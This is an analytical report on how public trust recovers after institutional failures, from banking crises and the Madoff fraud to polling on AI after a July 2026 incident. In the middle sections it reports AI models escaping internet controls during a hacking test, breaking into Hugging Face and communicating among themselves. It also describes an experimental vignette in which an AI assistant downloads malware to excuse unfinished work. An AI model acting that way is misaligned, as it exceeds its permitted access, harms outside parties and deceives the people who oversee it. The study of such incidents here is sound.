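The 5.2-point figure may partly reflect age. Within a country, whether someone has lived through a crisis depends only on when they were born, so the estimate compares older people with younger ones. Older people may distrust banks for other reasons, and the economists do not list age among the factors they controlled for. The figure also carries little information about 2008, because every respondent was alive that year and a country whose crisis came then has no comparison group. The estimate has to come from crises that ended before the youngest respondents were born, roughly the mid-1990s or earlier, which would explain why leaving out the 2008 crisis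 did not change the result.

Migrants offer a cleaner test because people now living in the same country lived through different events before they arrived. *Crises and confidence* (Osili and Paulson, 2014) compared immigrants to the United States from the same country of origin. Those who had lived through a systemic banking crisis were 11 percentage points less likely to use American banks than otherwise similar migrants who had not. All of them faced the same American banks, so the difference cannot reflect the current condition of banks in their home country. The study also measured whether people used banks, while the World Values Survey records only what people say. Migrants who left before a crisis may differ from those who left after it, but the result held under several methods of correcting for this. As in the survey of 52 countries, the effect was larger for people who were older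 at the time of the crisis.

Direct losses or scares also seem to lower trust in banks. In *Trust and Financial Crisis Experiences* (2013), van der Cruijsen, de Haan and Jansen found in Dutch surveys from 2006 to 2013 that customers of a bank that had run into problems trusted banks less than other people did. Bad experiences in the crisis also lowered people's trust in others generally.

The most detailed estimate of how such an effect fades comes from the stock market. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel tested the old idea that Americans who grew up in the Great Depression of the 1930s avoided shares for the rest of their lives. Using household surveys from 1964 to 2007, they calculated the average return on shares since the birth of each household's head. They estimated from the data how much weight to give recent years relative to distant ones.

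*Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (Gorman, 2009) reports that households with good lifetime experience (the top tenth) were about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than those with poor experience (the bottom tenth). The gap is large, given that 28.5% of households owned shares over the period. Households with good experience also put 5.7 percentage points more of their readily available savings into shares.

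Malmendier and Nagel controlled for wealth, income, age and survey year, so these gaps do not arise simply because richer or older households own more shares.

They used the crash of 2008 as an example. Shares lost about 36% that year after inflation, which should have lowered share ownership by about 6 percentage points among 30-year-olds and about 3 points among 60-year-olds, who had lived through more good years to offset it. About 20% of 30-year-olds owned shares. In 2009, the crash year made up 6.7% of a 30-year-old's weighted lifetime experience. Its weight would fall to 3.8% by age 40 and 1.7% by age 60, so more than 40% of the effect disappears in the first decade and three-quarters within 30 years.

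Fungáčová and colleagues found no such fading. The number of years since the crisis made no significant difference to trust in banks, and they concluded on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, that the harm persists however long ago the crisis was. That conclusion is probably too strong, because failing to detect a change does not prove that there was none. But the two results could both be right, because shareholders get a new return every year and good years dilute the memory of a bad one, while bank customers notice little when their bank simply works.

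Information may help restore trust when time alone does not. Valev's *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* found that people in Bulgaria who had lost money in a banking crisis were still more likely than others to expect another one 12 years later, even though the banks and the economy had improved dramatically. This was true only of less informed people. Among those better able or more motivated to evaluate the economy, expectations did not depend on past losses.

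### Reform, income or fading memory

Gallup considers three reasons why trust returned in the 25 countries: governments made banks safer, people felt better off, and memories of the crash faded.

Reform may explain why trust recovered in some countries. Several governments made banks hold more capital to absorb losses and supervised them more closely, and in Ireland, Greece and Portugal such changes were often conditions of European support. Jacobe also mentioned good results in stress tests, in which regulators check whether banks could survive a severe downturn, as a possible cause of the American improvement in 2013. Reform can't be sufficient, although it may be necessary, because Ireland and Greece both reformed under European conditions and confidence returned to its old level in only one of them. Fungáčová and colleagues wrote on VoxEU that researchers had not yet established whether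 better supervision and deposit insurance repair trust.

Rising incomes match the trend in trust better. Gallup found that confidence in banks closely followed how comfortable people felt living on their household income. Similarly, in its 2015 American polling, 39% of people who were satisfied with the way things were going in the country had confidence in banks, against 24% of those who were dissatisfied. Satisfied people also had more confidence in most other institutions, so a good economy may raise trust in banks without people learning anything new about them.

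Two findings from the United States are hard to reconcile with this account. According to ProMarket, the share of Americans who were angry about the economy fell from almost 60% in 2008 to 27% in 2018, yet trust in banks rose by only one point. On Gallup's strict question, confidence in banks rose from 30% to 38% in June 2020, during the pandemic recession. Confidence in schools and the medical system also jumped that year, so people may have been rallying around institutions in general.

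Fading memory seems too slow to explain the recovery by itself. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that more than half of a crash's effect on a 30-year-old remains after ten years, but the median country had regained 19 of its 20 lost points by 2020. The arrival of new adults also explains little. If a third of the people Gallup interviewed in 2025 had been too young to notice the crash, and each was 5.2 points more likely to trust banks as a result, the national figure would be less than 2 points higher. It has actually risen 26 points since 2012. The estimates of memory's effect come from other settings, so this comparison shows only that memory is unlikely to be the main cause.

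Researchers cannot cleanly separate these causes using the polls because they moved together. In most of the 25 countries, the new rules took effect in the same years that incomes recovered and the crash receded. The hardest-hit countries also often had to make the largest reforms, and they had the most trust to regain.

Causation may also run in more than one direction. Safer banks can lend more steadily and so raise incomes, in which case part of the effect attributed to income is due to reform. Gallup also found that countries with more confidence in banks tend to grow faster, and trust may contribute to that growth. The close match between trust and comfort may partly reflect mood, since the same respondents answer both questions and a cheerful person may answer both more favorably.

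Surveys that followed the same people for many years would help, and so would comparisons of countries with similar economies that reformed at different times. Without them, the next recession will be informative, particularly if it does not begin in the banks. Trust should fall even where banks remain sound if it depends mainly on household finances, but it should hold up better than in 2009 if people have noticed that banks are safer.

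## How much people trust AI developers and regulators, and what the July 2026 incident changed

AI institutions had less trust to lose before the July 2026 incident than banks had before the 2008 crisis, when 57% of people in the median hard-hit country had confidence in banks. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

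Pew had asked the same two questions in 2024, and the totals hide a lot of movement between the parties.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The share of Republicans who doubted government regulation fell by 9 points after their party took the White House in January 2025, while the share of Democrats who did rose by 20. Much of what Americans tell pollsters about AI regulators therefore probably reflects their opinion of the president. The overall figure for companies stayed at 59% only because the two parties moved in opposite directions. Axios (2026) found the same split in its annual ranking of company reputations with the pollster Harris.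 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

Meanwhile, AI use grew. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew reworded the question in between. In the research institute NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November.

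Growing use and low trust are compatible if people use chatbots for low-risk tasks. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information and 10% for emotional support. The 20% who asked for medical advice were presumably taking a bigger risk. Some people also have little choice. In a Rutgers University survey, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI.

Trust in AI was already falling before July 2026. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, used daily Morning Consult surveys to calculate net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average for ten AI brands in the United States peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. On a separate question, the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Laughlin notes that the downturn coincided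 with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, chatbots implicated in mental-health and privacy incidents, and AI-generated fakes.

Other pollsters found a similar decline. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, so it measures trust in the companies that build AI only indirectly.

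### What people doubt, and where

Morning Consult also asked Americans which statements about AI companies they agreed with. The statements fit fairly well into the three grounds of trust in Mayer and colleagues' theory (ability, benevolence and integrity). On ability, 24% agreed that the companies are innovative and their technology impressive. Only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products do, which is close to benevolence. On integrity, 13% agreed that the companies were upfront about risks, and 12% that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. All these shares are low, partly because respondents with no view would not have agreed with any statement. Still, people were about half as likely to say that AI companies have good motives as that they have impressive technology.

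The government again scored lower than the companies when Laughlin's team asked who can be trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14, banks −7 and the federal government −28. But in June, 62% of likely voters in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, wanted the government to lead on safety standards, while 24% wanted companies to. People can doubt that officials will do a job well and still not want companies to oversee themselves.

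Trust is often much higher outside the United States. ChatGPT's net trust in spring 2026 was 18 points in the United States and lower in Britain (11), Australia (7) and Canada (3), but it averaged about 41 in the other 24 countries that Morning Consult tracked and was above 70 in Nigeria and India. Over the previous year, it fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia.

Laughlin attributes the low scores to the English-speaking rich world, but this seems too narrow. Sweden and the Netherlands both scored about 10, slightly below Britain, and France, Japan and Germany were only a few points above the United States. Trust is low in most rich countries on the list, though South Korea (47) and Saudi Arabia (55) are clear exceptions. All of these figures also describe opinions of a product, and someone in Lagos who finds ChatGPT useful may have no opinion about the company behind it.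 In Britain, where the question was about the firms, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reported that most people had a negative opinion of them, though tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including a highly capable one that it used only internally. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, and into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI later wrote that it had disabled some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could really do. It described the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

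The public learned about the incident in stages. Hugging Face announced a security breach in mid-July, but the public did not yet know that OpenAI's models were involved. *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026), written for the technology site Engadget, covered OpenAI's admission on 22 July. *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026) covered a second disclosure on 29 July.

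OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, according to *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026). OpenAI wrote that the models, which it ran as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), had unexpectedly begun to communicate with one another during the tests. The report also includes a plan to make the company's research infrastructure more secure.

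The incident was serious enough to count as a first test of how trust in AI institutions responds to failure, because the world's best-known AI company had lost control of its models during a safety test and an outside company was harmed as a result.

### The same questions before and after

A fair test of whether the July incident changed trust needs one pollster to ask the same question in the same words shortly before mid-July and again after 22 July. Two YouGov polls for *The Economist* come closest. YouGov interviewed 1,604 American adult citizens from 29 May to 1 June (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and 1,559 from 25 to 27 July (YouGov, 2026). Both polls included questions about whether people trust AI to make ethical decisions and how fast AI is advancing.

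Three other survey series are less well timed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults that began before OpenAI's admission and ended after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed most of the same people in both of its rounds, but the second round ended on 19 July. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest record, but its latest interviews took place in June.

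| Pollster | Answer | Earlier reading | Later reading | Later interviews took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Does not trust AI to make ethical decisions | 75% (29 May–1 June 2026) | 73% (25–27 July 2026) | After the admission |
| YouGov | Trusts AI to make ethical decisions | 7% (same poll) | 11% (same poll) | After |
| YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (same poll) | 63% (same poll) | After |
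| Rutgers | Has confidence in AI to act in the public interest | About 46% (late 2024) | 46% (5 July–1 August 2026) | Before and after |
| Rutgers | Is angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (5 July–1 August 2026) | Before and after |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (17 February–20 March 2026) | 68% (16 June–19 July 2026) | Before |
| Annenberg | Expects AI's impact on the US to be negative | 42% (17 February–20 March 2026) | 39% (16 June–19 July 2026) | Before |
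| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (9–15 June 2025) | 52% (22–28 June 2026) | Before |

YouGov's polls show no loss of trust. Distrust on the ethics question went from 75% to 73%, and the share who trusted AI rose by 4 points. Chance can shift the distrust figure by about 4 points between two polls of this size, so the small drop is not evidence that people trusted AI more. But a large loss of trust is unlikely, because YouGov would rarely have measured a drop in distrust if it had really grown by more than about 3 points.

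Answers to the question about speed show the same pattern, and they changed more in May, when there was no incident to explain it. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 14 May that 71% of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast. By 1 June the share had fallen six points to 65%, three times the fall between June and July, although the earlier poll may have worded the question slightly differently.

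Results by party changed more than the totals. The share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% in the earlier poll (YouGov, 2026) to 56% in late July, while among independents it rose from 59% to 65%. Each group has only a few hundred respondents and the shifts are in opposite directions, so neither is good evidence of a reaction to the incident.

The Rutgers survey appears to show a big rise in anger since late 2024, but some of it may come from other AI news during those nearly two years rather than from the July 2026 incident. Confidence in AI stayed at about 46% because the parties switched positions again, with Democrats falling from 56% to 44% and Republicans rising from 45% to 56%.

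The Rutgers data could provide a better test than the published totals. Interviews ran for 28 days, and OpenAI's admission came late on the 17th day or early on the 18th, so if the pollsters worked at an even pace, about 3,100 people answered before the news and about 2,000 after it. Comparing the two groups would detect a shift of a few points. The researchers recruited volunteers online to fill quotas, and early respondents may differ from late ones, but weighting could correct for part of that difference.

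Opinion was much the same by the autumn, although the evidence is weaker. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC. Pew's figure for "too quickly" was 63% in February. If the summer's disclosures had alarmed many people about the pace of AI, the October figure would probably have been higher.

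ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. According to NewsRadio 740 KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 57% thought AI was bad for society and 73% saw a high risk that it would lead to hacking into secure systems. The hacking figure is the most likely to reflect the July incident, but there is no matching question from the spring to compare it with. People were already worried about security in February, when 71% told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure.

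Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reported a HarrisX poll from July in which 36% of registered voters had an unfavourable view of AI. The gap between that figure and October's 57% does not show that opinion worsened by 21 points in three months, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Wording alone can produce a gap of that size, as it did in the two American measures of confidence in banks.

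### OpenAI's ratings and its users

The questions YouGov repeated are about AI in general. Someone who read about the break-in might reasonably conclude that OpenAI had been careless without changing her view of whether AI can make ethical decisions. The incident should therefore affect ratings of OpenAI first.

In March and April 2026, 32% of Americans trusted OpenAI to do the right thing at least to some extent, 23% did not, and 44% had no opinion. Its net trust of 9 points was well below Google's Gemini (23) and Microsoft's Copilot (21), and had fallen about 2 points in a year. These ratings, like those in the Axios ranking from May, predate the break-in. They are a baseline for measuring how the break-in affected OpenAI's reputation, which is not yet known.

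Morning Consult is well placed to run it because the company surveys people about each brand every day, with 700 to 5,000 interviews a month per country. At the upper end of that range, a 3-point fall between June and August would be clear. Because so many people are undecided, the change among those who had no opinion of OpenAI in April might be more informative. If they first heard of OpenAI through the break-in, distrust could rise while the share who trust it stayed the same.

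User numbers are a poor guide to the incident's effect. Unlike banks in 2008, ChatGPT is growing, so new users can hide the loss of existing ones. The share of American adults who use it rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in February 2026, or nearly 1 point a month. If the break-in had driven away one adult in a hundred, growth at that pace would have replaced them by September. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer, up from 50% in late 2024, but that figure covers every company's tools, so it cannot show whether anyone left OpenAI in late July.

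Any drop in AI use after July would also be hard to attribute to the incident, because the Annenberg panel recorded a drop before the admission. Between its two rounds, the share of people who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. School holidays might explain some of this, but the increase in non-users was largest among people over 65, from 25% to 34%.

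Users are also unlikely to abandon AI products all at once. Bank customers rush to withdraw their money partly because each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. If a million people stop using ChatGPT, it works just as well for the others, so even a user who expects everyone else to leave has no reason to hurry.

### Why opinion barely moved

One explanation is that little trust was left to lose. If 75% of people already say they do not trust AI to make ethical decisions and only 7% say they do, a scandal can move few people from yes to no. But this can only be part of the explanation, since 35% of Americans had not yet said that AI was advancing too quickly and 46% still expressed confidence in AI in the Rutgers survey. A yes/no question also misses people whose distrust grows stronger. YouGov (2026) used a finer scale in February, when 58% trusted AI "not much" or "not at all". Using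 the same scale after the incident would show whether people had moved from "not much" to "not at all".

Countries with higher trust offer a clearer test of this explanation. In India and Brazil, ChatGPT's net trust was above 50, so it had plenty of room to fall. If trust fell there after July but did not change in the United States, the low American starting point would be a good explanation. If trust did not change in any of the three countries, that would suggest the incident did not matter much to most people.

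Sceptics may also have learned nothing new from the break-in. Someone who already believed that AI companies were moving too fast and could not be trusted to limit harm would have seen the July news as one more example. Bank customers in 2007 had much higher expectations, so the crash surprised them more. If this explanation is right, the lack of movement is weak evidence of how the public would react to a kind of failure it does not already expect.

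Public attention probably mattered more. In the Annenberg panel's June–July round, 24% of people had heard little or nothing about AI, and the share was 47% among those who had not used it in the past month. Before the incident, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and few people outside the software industry have any reason to know Hugging Face. The break-in also competed with other news. YouGov's late July poll asked about the cost of a war with Iran, which 60% of Americans thought was too high.

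Focus groups give some support to this explanation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in late July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women responded to messages about the risks of AI. The message that worked with all four groups began with current problems, such as jobs and children's safety, then presented the Hugging Face break-in as an example of emerging ones, and ended with possible catastrophes. People therefore seem to find the incident persuasive once somebody explains it. This evidence is weak because focus groups are small, the break-in was only one part of a longer message, and the researchers measured immediate reactions, which may fade within days.

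Another difference from the banking crises is that the known victims were technology firms. Trust in banks suffered most where the crisis reached people's own money, as in Cyprus. No ordinary ChatGPT user lost money or had an account frozen because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Annenberg's data fit this pattern. Between the two rounds, the share of people who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while their view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Neighbours can see a data centre and expect it to affect their own lives, for instance through electricity bills. The increase also suggests that polls on AI are precise enough to detect real shifts. Pew's polls recorded another shift after the release of ChatGPT, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer. It has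 stayed within 2 points of 52% since.

The polls were coarse in a different way, because the questions that YouGov repeated did not cover the institutions at fault. Pew's February questions about confidence in companies and in the government would come closest, but anyone repeating them would have to account for the party shifts of the past two years. A fall in confidence among Democrats alone could continue a trend that began before the break-in. There would be much stronger evidence that the break-in had an effect if confidence also fell among Republicans, whose confidence in both companies and the government had been rising.

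YouGov also polled early, finishing on 27 July, five days after the news of OpenAI's admission, two days before the second disclosure and a month before the technical report. Confidence in banks in the median hard-hit country kept falling until 2012, and much of the damage came from what people learned and suffered after the first shock. If most Americans had still not heard about the break-in by late July, their trust could fall months later without any new incident, as they learn about this one from courts, politicians and campaigners.

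## How one firm's failure lowers trust in its rivals and its regulators

Within days of OpenAI admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the president of Replit, which makes AI coding tools, warned that the whole industry should prepare for more such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported the warning and called a proper understanding of the break-in vital to the industry's success. Replit had nothing to do with the break-in, but it could still suffer from spillover, the loss of trust in firms or regulators that were not at fault.

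One firm's failure can lower trust in its rivals because people may see firms of the same kind as alike and conclude that the others are probably no better. It can also lower trust in regulators, whom people may blame for not preventing it. Someone who reads about fraud at a bank may decide that bankers are crooks, that the inspectors are useless, or both.

### Contagion between Indian banks

The run on a sound co-operative bank in Gujarat in March 2001 was part of a wider panic. The panic began at Madhavpura Mercantile Cooperative Bank (so named in the economics blog The Leap Journal, 2006), which had lent stockbrokers the equivalent of nearly 80% of its deposits. When Madhavpura failed, customers ran on several other co-operative banks in the state.

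Economists can rarely study how a bank's failure spreads, because governments usually rescue large banks first. India's government did not rescue the failed bank, and Gujarat's economy grew by 9.8% that year, so a recession cannot explain the runs on other banks. In *Interbank Contagion at Work*, Iyer and Peydro (2011) found that banks that had lent more to the failed bank suffered larger withdrawals, and that the effect was stronger at weak banks.

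*The Achilles' Heel of Interbank Markets* (Iyer and Peydró-Alcalde, 2007), an earlier draft of the study, defines a large withdrawal as a loss of more than 12.75% of a bank's deposits, which happened to a fifth of the banks. Heavy lending to the failed bank raised the chance of a large withdrawal by 34 percentage points. Lending to other banks made no difference, so depositors were not simply avoiding all banks that lent to other banks.

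The draft found no significant difference in risk or profitability between exposed and unexposed banks before the failure, which is some evidence that customers weren't reacting to other reckless choices by the exposed banks. Some of the depositors who left were other banks, which presumably knew more than households did. But the effect also appeared at banks with no other banks as depositors, so ordinary customers seem to have reacted to the exposure too.

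Many of these customers could therefore tell, at least roughly, a bank in danger from a safe one, but others could not or did not try. The bank that Iyer and Puri studied had almost no money at stake in the failed bank, and no newspaper had reported that it was in trouble. As far as its customers could see, the main similarity was that both banks were co-operatives in the same city.

By contrast, deposits at public-sector banks grew by 2.6% in the city and 3.7% across the state between March and June. Deposits often grow anyway, so these figures alone do not prove that the money moved there, but most of the people who had withdrawn told interviewers that they preferred a government-owned bank. The public seems to have distrusted co-operative banks as a group but not government-owned ones, and exposure to the failed bank affected how badly each co-operative suffered.

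Iyer and Peydró-Alcalde also review evidence from other crises. After Mexico's currency crisis of the mid-1990s, depositors in Argentina ran mainly on weak banks, and another study found that depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico disciplined risky banks. The banks that failed in the Chicago panic of 1932 were already weak before it. The Chicago result is less informative about depositors, since a strong bank can survive a run it did nothing to cause.

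Share prices show a similar pattern. Studies of large American bank failures found that investors marked down the surviving banks most if their assets resembled those of the failed bank. This spillover is fairly sensible, because a bank with the same kinds of loans may well have the same problems.

### Honest advisers after the Madoff fraud

Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones, collapsed in December 2008. Its victims disclosed investments of more than $20 billion with his firm (Gurun, 2016). *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) tested whether the fraud also hurt investment advisers who had no part in it.

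Researchers identified Bernard Madoff's victims from court documents and compared communities that had many victims with those that had few. Madoff had drawn his clients mainly from wealthy, older Jewish investors, so news of the losses travelled through particular social circles. Residents of the exposed communities withdrew money from their own advisers and put more into banks, and the advisers there were more likely to close. A law firm's blog post, *Madoff Ponzi Scam Caused Investors to Pull $363B in Investments, Reports Study*, puts the total withdrawn at $363 billion. If that figure is right, the withdrawals were about 18 times the $20 billion in losses that victims had disclosed.

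The stock market was crashing at the same time, but it crashed for exposed and unexposed communities alike. However, places with many Madoff victims were richer than most, and rich investors may have reacted differently to the crash, so the result depends on how well the economists allowed for such differences.

Deposit insurance probably explains why people moved money into banks just as confidence in banks was collapsing. An adviser's client has to rely more on the adviser's honesty than an insured depositor does on a bank's. In Gujarat, too, people who fled one kind of private institution moved their money to a place where the state backed it.

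Gurun and colleagues found that advisers who were able to steal from their clients lost more business than others. Advisers who offered services such as financial planning lost less. Planning may have given clients a reason to trust the adviser, as loans seem to have done for customers of the Indian bank, but clients who buy such advice may have been more loyal to begin with.

The withdrawals could also reflect lost faith in the regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment firms, had investigated Madoff several times but discovered the fraud only when his sons turned him in. A client of an honest adviser might have feared that the adviser was also a fraud, or that the SEC wouldn't notice if he were. Clients whose advisers could steal from them had the most reason to worry about the SEC missing a fraud, so the withdrawals probably reflected lost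 trust in both advisers and the regulator.

### Blame for governments and supervisors

Stevenson and Wolfers's *Trust in Public Institutions over the Business Cycle* compares countries after the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. In countries where unemployment rose most, people lost the most confidence in institutions, especially the government and the financial sector. American polls over several decades also suggest that trust in institutions rises and falls with the economy.

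This looks like blame, and Americans seem to have been selective about whom they held responsible. In Gallup's polls, their confidence in banks collapsed between 2007 and 2012, while their average confidence in all institutions held steady. Unemployment might also make people gloomy about everything, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Stevenson and Wolfers also compared American states and found the same pattern, but much weaker. This makes sense if people blame whoever they think is in charge. A worker who loses a job when one state's economy slumps has less reason to blame the national government or Wall Street than one who loses a job in a national crash. Alternatively, the differences in trust between countries may partly reflect things other than unemployment, such as harsher budget cuts, in which case comparing countries would exaggerate the effect of unemployment.

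A supervisor can nevertheless end up more trusted than the firms it supervises. In a 2025 survey, long after the Dutch state had rescued several large banks, Dutch households trusted the country's central bank and supervisor more than they trusted financial institutions. The survey cannot show how far trust in the supervisor fell after 2008, but it suggests that failures among supervised firms need not permanently destroy trust in their supervisor.

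It is less obvious whom the public would blame for an AI failure. A depositor may well know that a central bank inspects banks, but few people could name the official body, if any, that should have stopped OpenAI's test from going wrong. Blame for a larger disaster might therefore fall on the government in general. Even before OpenAI's admission, most Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so many of them would readily blame it for a disaster. This could also indirectly lower trust in rival companies, because people who think nobody enforces the rules have little reason to believe a company that says it follows them.

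### Whether people judge all AI systems by one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one assistant's misconduct changes how people judge others of its kind, using two online experiments with about 1,400 Americans. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its unfinished work, which got colleagues into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing much happened. Participants rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

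| Assistant in the story | Group that people rated | Rating after ordinary conduct | Rating after misconduct | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (first experiment) | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human (first experiment) | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AI called Ezal (second experiment) | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Human called Ezal (second experiment) | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

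In the first experiment, misconduct hurt the reputation of both groups, and the difference in how much each suffered could be due to chance. In the second, misconduct by one AI made people think worse of AIs in general, but misconduct by one human did not change their view of humans in general.

The "double standard" in the title refers to a difference in how far opinion moved. Even after the misconduct, people thought AIs in general less likely to act immorally than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15). People have met thousands of humans and read about many villains, so one more wrongdoer barely changes their opinion of humans. They have far less experience of AI, so a larger reaction to a single case may be reasonable. Manoli and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people see AIs as one uniform group.

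Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested that explanation in *Algorithmic Transference*. Their 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, mostly used stories about errors in public services. One was a news report from Arkansas about a disabled woman whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a person had. They then rated, on a 7-point scale, how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Technology workers showed a similar gap in another study, so ignorance of computers does not seem to be the cause.

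The main comparison has no group that read about no failure, so it cannot rule out that participants already expected algorithms to make more mistakes. A further study makes this less likely. When people learned that different contractors built the states' algorithms and that these had very little in common, the gap shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19. If the gap came from a general dislike of algorithms, it should have stayed about the same. However, the wording participants read was heavy-handed, and few companies could honestly say that their AI has almost nothing in common with a rival's.

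The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. This result is harder to interpret, because people may just think a human check reduces errors.

An AI failure at one public body can also lower trust in others that use AI. After reading that one police department's algorithm for preventing child abuse had failed, people rated their trust in a different department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7. They rated it at 4.02 when both departments relied on a person. By the study's estimate, the expectation of further errors explains only about a quarter of this gap. Dislike of algorithms in police work may explain much of the rest.

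More recently, Dai, Wang and colleagues ran four experiments for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) and again found that people generalise more from an AI's error than from a human's. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People's opinions of the AI carried over only partly between tasks. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues also describe *One Bad Apple* (2024), in which a poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

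Experiments like these are better evidence of what happens when people notice a failure than of how many people will notice it. Everyone in an experiment reads the story, and Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of the people they recruited, mostly for incomplete answers or for failing a test of attention or comprehension. They also did not test whether the effect lasts. These limits could help explain why the YouGov polls found no loss of trust in AI after the July 2026 incident.

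### When rivals gain

Rivals can also gain from a failure, since some customers who leave one firm move to another. Suppose a company with 100 million users loses 5 million of them, and half of those move to a rival while the other half give up on AI. A rival with 20 million users has a net gain unless more than 12.5% of its own users quit, but for a rival with 100 million users the threshold is only 2.5%. Small competitors therefore have more to gain from a leader's failure, provided people have heard of them. Before the break-in, most Americans had no opinion even of Anthropic.

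Opinions of AI brands do not always move together. In the year before the incident, seven of the ten leading brands lost net trust in the United States, but Google's Gemini gained six points, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*. During a boycott of OpenAI early in 2026, some users moved to Anthropic. EMARKETER's *OpenAI turmoil raises reputational stakes for brands* interprets this as a sign of low loyalty to AI companies. If so, Anthropic may not keep the new users for long.

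Fast Company (2026) gives Anthropic more credit, arguing that the company gained during its dispute with the Pentagon because it had spent years backing its stated values with choices that required sacrifice. One example is its public document on how it trains its models to behave. The argument is plausible because any company can advertise safety, so customers have reason to discount promises that require no sacrifice. But the commentator was explaining a success after the event, and similar sacrifices that brought in no customers would have attracted less comment. The article also notes that businesses find it harder to leave an AI system the longer they use it. Business customers are therefore probably slower to switch than people who use a chatbot at home.

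How much a failure lowers trust in rival firms depends largely on whether people blame AI or the company. In one experiment by Longoni and colleagues, people who read about an algorithm's failure more strongly expected a second failure (5.14) than people who read about a brand's failure (4.21). Participants thought that people, not algorithms, had made the decisions behind the brand's failure. A scandal about reckless managers should therefore harm competitors less than a scandal about a machine that did something nobody intended.

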